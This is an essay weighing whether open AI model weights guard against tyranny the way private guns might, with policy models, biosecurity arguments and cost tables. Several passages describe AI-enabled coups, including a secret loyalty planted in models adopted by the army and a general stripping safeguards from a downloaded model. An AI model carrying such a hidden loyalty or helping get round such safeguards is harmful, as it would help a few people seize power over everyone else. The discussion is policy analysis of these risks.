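A model on a memory stick can survive a ban as easily as a hidden rifle. But the rifle's owner hopes that police and soldiers will be afraid to come to the door, and a file doesn't create that fear. If weights protect people from a tyrant, they must do so in some other way.

### Why rulers need willing people

In 1741 the philosopher David Hume observed that a Roman emperor might rule his subjects by force but had to win over his own guards. A ruler needs the willing help of many people. In 1989 East Germany, a country of 16 million, had about 91,000 full-time secret police employees and roughly twice as many informers.

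Private weapons can make it more dangerous for a state's agents to arrest people. In *The Gulag Archipelago*, Alexander Solzhenitsyn imagined Soviet citizens using axes, hammers and pokers to ambush the men who came to arrest them at night. He thought the secret police would soon have run short of officers, and his argument would be stronger for citizens with guns.

Armed householders can deter officers even if few of them fight. Suppose an officer makes 200 arrests a year and one household in 500 shoots at him (both numbers are invented). His chance of getting through the year without facing gunfire is (499/500)²⁰⁰, or about 67 percent. Many people would leave a job with a one in three chance of a gunfight each year. A determined government can raise the pay, send bigger squads or punish the families of people who shoot, and Saddam Hussein always found enough men, but each of these measures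 puts some burden on the government.

Soldiers also refuse orders for reasons that have little to do with guns. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but their commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, staff blocked the corridors with furniture, and the legislators voted against martial law within three hours. The crowds outside both buildings were mostly unarmed.

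### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could free rulers from needing people's cooperation. Even a dictator now relies on soldiers, officials and workers, and their ability to refuse spreads power through society. If AI systems could do those jobs, a ruler could replace the people with machines that obey only him. Episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview with Davidson, also begins with how coups work without AI.

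The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could hide a loyalty in a model that the army and the ministries later adopt. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use its skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design against everyone else.

Machines also weaken the deterrent effect of private guns. If the government in the earlier example sent robots to make the 200 arrests, it would face gunfire 0.4 times a year on average. If each robot cost a hypothetical $20,000 and each shooting destroyed one, the government would lose at most about $8,000 a year, and no officers would resign because of the shootings.

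Rulers also need people to pay taxes. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, raised this with Canadian senators in February 2026. He credited the researcher David Duvenaud with the idea that people who no longer pay taxes because AI does their work will not get proper representation (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). Some oil states already govern with little tax from their citizens, and many of them are autocracies, though Norway is not.

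No government can yet replace its army in this way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that drones in Ukraine still need factories, operators and mechanics. A robot army would need technicians too, and they could refuse orders. But a ruler can watch and reward a few thousand technicians more easily than several hundred thousand soldiers. Governments will probably automate office work first, since language models can already sort informers' reports. That would remove some of the clerks who might have leaked a document or lost a file on purpose.

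### What private weights could restore

A model on a dissident's laptop won't make a robot hesitate. The strongest argument for open weights is that they help people resist while rulers still need human beings, and help other institutions keep up once rulers no longer do.

Model weights would probably help protesters most by helping them organize. Recent protest movements have been smaller than those of the 1990s, which Chenoweth thinks is one reason fewer of them succeed. In a country of 50 million, the drop Chenoweth measured would mean 700,000 fewer protesters. A model can translate leaflets, answer newcomers' questions and draw up rotas, which might help a small group of volunteers manage a much larger crowd. But large crowds win partly because soldiers change sides, so a crowd's size would help less as machines replaced soldiers.

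People can also use open weights to get information when a government cuts off the internet. A downloaded model could explain how to stop bleeding, or what the constitution allows the police to do. An offline encyclopedia could do some of this more reliably, though it couldn't answer a follow-up question.

Detecting abuses is a better example because it gives people a reason to want the weights rather than just an account with an AI company. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, contained 11.5 million documents, and more than 370 journalists worked on them for about a year. If a local model took ten seconds to read each document, one machine would need 3.6 years, but 20 machines would finish in about ten weeks. The journalists would not have to send any stolen pages to an AI company. The Panama Papers helped bring down the prime minister of Iceland, but it is unclear whether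 such a leak would trouble a dictator who controls the newspapers.

The industry emphasises cyber defence. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in July that open models give American developers and security staff more tools. Activists might use such tools to break into the ruler's computers. That would be the closest equivalent to shooting back, though a government with more compute would have the advantage.

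Institutions may benefit more than households, just as Madison relied on state governments to lead his militia. A court, a provincial government or an opposition party with its own model could check the executive's claims without depending on the executive's supplier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent groups access to advanced AI, so that no small group has it alone. That doesn't require publishing the weights, and they also ask developers to guard their models against theft and tampering. But publication would give access to institutions that a hostile government had excluded.

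Open weights can also remove an obstacle to tyranny. A general who wants to use a closed model to plan a coup has to get past both its safeguards and the company's staff. The staff may refuse, as Anthropic did when it wouldn't let the military use its models for domestic surveillance. If he downloads an open model, he can strip out the safeguards without anyone's permission. This matters most in a poor country whose army can neither pressure an AI company nor build its own model.

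### Confiscation and copying

Guns are separate objects, so a government can collect them. Australia bought back and destroyed about 650,000 after a mass shooting in 1996. A tyrant can do the same by force. Seizing a laptop that holds a model's weights accomplishes little if someone else has a copy. In this respect, weights are better suited to resisting a government than guns are.

But copying weights doesn't deprive a ruler of them. When the veterans in Athens, Tennessee, took rifles from the armoury, the deputies could no longer use those rifles. A dissident who downloads a model takes nothing from the police, who can download it too. Police can also seize the graphics cards that run the largest models, just as they can seize guns.

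A mistaken decision to publish model weights is also permanent, because the weights cannot be recalled. Australia could change its policy on semi-automatic rifles and recover most of them, but no government can recover a published model that turns out to help people make a deadly virus.

### Attack and defence

Commey asks who has to wait when a developer withholds a model. Some attackers can steal it, copy it through distillation or use a foreign equivalent, but defenders with little money often can't. Withholding the model may therefore delay these defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

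In his model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives everyone the AI model at once, so it raises the group's chance of having the capability at that date by the same amount. The table applies his illustrative rates over one year.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Increase from publishing the weights |
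|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Casual attackers with no other source | no end | 0% | 100 points |

A secret police force belongs in the first row, or may already have a good AI model. If it does, Commey's model implies that withholding another AI model takes nothing from the police and may deprive their opponents of a tool. This is the best formal version of the defenders' argument. The third row is the best reply, because publication most helps people who could not otherwise have obtained such a model, including amateur criminals.

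Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing a model with ordinary safeguards was the best policy in 43.6 percent of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31.3 percent, and permanent control in 18.3 percent. Publishing with minimal safeguards was best in only 6.8 percent, because even removable safeguards discourage some casual misuse. These percentages are shares of the combinations he tested, not probabilities. The results depended heavily on the assumed level of casual misuse. Permanent control was best in 2.5 percent of the combinations with the least casual misuse and in 38.2 percent of those with the most.

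Defenders also have to put the model to use. When Commey added delays between publication and effective use, immediate publication worked better than the head start only if defenders got the model working sooner than skilled attackers. That would be hard for a human rights group with four employees and no programmer.

### The good guy with an AI

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls people who expect friendly models to stop hostile ones the "good guy with an AI" people, after the gun slogan. Their argument is better for software than for guns, because an armed bystander can stop only an attacker in front of him, while a programmer who fixes a flaw can protect everyone who installs the fix.

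However, people are often slow to install software fixes. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used it to hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Attackers need only one machine that nobody has updated, and AI can help them search for it. Commey also notes that generating attacks often takes fewer resources than checking every fix. In Open Forum, Wroe warns of a destructive period before attackers and defenders could reach any balance, and he prefers gradual release so that defenders can keep pace.

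The slogan is much harder to defend in biology. A gun may deter a burglar because the owner can shoot him. Someone who releases a virus may be anonymous, far away or willing to die, and a victim gains nothing from having a virus of her own. Protection comes from vaccines, masks, clean air and screening of DNA orders, which individuals mostly can't provide for themselves.

AI could speed up vaccine design, but design was already the fast part of developing a COVID vaccine. Moderna settled on its design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after trials, and by then more than 1.6 million people had died of the disease worldwide.

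In Commey's formulas, if defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year and attackers acquire the capability at a rate of λ, the defenders finish first with probability μ/(μ + λ), provided that nobody publishes the model meanwhile. If attackers take one year on average, defenders who need ten weeks to repair software would finish first about 84 percent of the time, and defenders who need two years for a vaccine would finish first 33 percent of the time. These waiting times are invented, but no plausible ones would make vaccines as quick as software updates.

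Hinton makes the same objection in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He expects AI to make it relatively easy to design something like COVID, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos", and thinks publishing the weights of large models makes this much easier.

Alexander is less worried, because most bioterrorists have been ineffective. The median number of deaths in the incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the ban he predicts should come while attacks are still small. But the median is a poor measure of a danger that comes almost entirely from the worst case. Alexander also acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might never be a small attack to serve as a warning.

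The evidence that models help amateurs is also disputed. Farahany (2025), in *The AI Control Paradox, Open Source Models*, describes an exercise in which MIT students used chatbots to plan potential bioweapons in an hour. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho objected that much of what they found was on Wikipedia. His criticism is fair, but the exercise took place in 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. Making a virus also takes laboratory skill, which written instructions only partly replace.

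### Nuclear weapons at Radio Shack

Hinton has compared open models to nuclear weapons. At a conference in Toronto on 9 February 2024, he called for a rule against publishing big models, saying that publishing them was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. His reason was that bad actors could fine-tune the models for "all sorts of bad things". IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton* has the fullest quotation, and Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024) reported the comparison the same day in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*. Hinton had used it before, in an argument on X with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* takes its title from Hinton's post.

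In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, the legal scholar applies the good-guy argument to nuclear weapons, pointing out that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country the bomb. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz came fairly close to proposing this in 1981, when he argued that a slow spread of nuclear weapons would make governments more cautious. But he was writing about states, which have territory to lose, and did not propose selling nuclear weapons to the public.

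Societies have let private people own some powerful weapons, but the rules generally get stricter as the number of people one owner could kill at once goes up. In the early United States, merchants armed their ships with cannon, and in wartime the government licensed some of them to capture enemy vessels. Swiss soldiers keep army rifles at home. Americans can buy most rifles and pistols after a background check, but they need a licence or permit for high explosives. They also need federal approval to buy a machine gun, which must have been registered before May 1986. Private possession of a nuclear or biological weapon is a crime.

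Models don't have a fixed place on that scale. One that translates letters isn't a weapon. One that finds flaws in hospital computers is perhaps closer to explosives, which are useful in quarries but rarely sold without a licence. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would belong with biological weapons, even if it also did other things well. The same model could do all three. Farahany raises the option of leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach to release, which would at least avoid treating all models alike.

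Hinton's comparison was wrong about the models available in February 2024. The best open models then were far weaker than today's, and they caused no harm on a nuclear scale. The comparison may still prove right as a warning about later models.

Hinton himself has since said, in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), that nuclear weapons are good only for blowing things up, while AI will do wonderful things in medicine and education. He also thinks AI is much harder to monitor. He was explaining why nobody will stop the development of AI, which is compatible with wanting to keep the weights closed. But the good uses are also a reason to publish the weights, because keeping them closed could hold back medicine and education in a way that restricting nuclear weapons did not.

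Farahany has her law students argue that weights are like nuclear material, then offers the reply that uranium doesn't improve when people copy it. She gives the example of Chinese researchers downloading Meta's Llama and turning it into DeepSeek. This is mostly mistaken, since DeepSeek trained its main models itself and used Llama only for some smaller versions. The more important difference is that nobody can copy uranium at all. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling a scarce metal that takes huge plants to enrich. In AI, the scarce material is chips, so the nuclear precedent supports controlling chips more than it supports controlling files.

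Hinton's own solution resembles the good-guy argument but relies on fewer defenders. He told One Decision that the people with the most resources should build powerful, benevolent AIs to control the malicious ones. Later in the interview he called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg oligarchs and made clear that he did not trust them to control AI. That leaves open whom he would trust, which matters to anyone who fears tyranny.

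### Open weights as insurance

A person can accept that open weights cause harm every year and still want them, just as people buy fire insurance for houses that never burn. The argument then depends on how much harm open weights cause and how much protection they would provide in a disaster.

Let *C* be the yearly cost of misuse that open weights add, *p* the yearly chance of tyranny without them, *f* the fraction by which they reduce that chance, and *L* the loss if tyranny comes. Open weights are worth having if *p* × *f* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose that the added misuse costs $20 billion a year, the chance of tyranny is 1 in 500, open weights reduce it by 5 percent, and the loss is $50 trillion. These numbers are invented, and putting a price on tyranny is crude. The yearly benefit would be 0.002 × 0.05 × $50 trillion, or $5 billion. That is a quarter of the cost, so open weights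 would not be worth having.

| Change to the starting numbers | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | −$15 billion |
| Chance of tyranny is 1 in 100 | $25 billion | +$5 billion |
| Loss is $250 trillion | $25 billion | +$5 billion |
| Open weights reduce the chance by 25% | $25 billion | +$5 billion |
| Misuse costs $4 billion | $5 billion | +$1 billion |
| Open weights raise the chance by 5% | −$5 billion | −$25 billion |

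Making *p*, *L* or *f* five times larger has the same effect, but *f* is the most uncertain of the three. Everyone agrees that tyranny is possible and terrible, so *p* and *L* are above zero, but nobody has shown that *f*, which is the protection claim expressed as a number, is above zero too. It could even be negative if open models help police and plotters more than they help dissidents, and then a greater danger of tyranny would be a reason against publishing. The value of *f* therefore decides the result. At the starting numbers, open weights would have to prevent one tyranny in five for their benefits to match their harms.

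Commey's model allows a similar calculation because it includes a possible one-time loss from keeping models under control, which covers both political capture and failures of the provider. He sets this loss at zero in his main example but varies it in the 2,048 combinations. Permanent control was the best option in 25.8 percent of the combinations with the smallest loss and 12.7 percent of those with the largest.

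The table leaves out catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. If open weights added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $100 trillion, their expected yearly cost would rise by $10 billion, which would turn each $5 billion gain in the table into a $5 billion loss. At 1 in 1,000, the added cost would be $100 billion a year, as much as open weights would be worth at the starting numbers if they made tyranny impossible.
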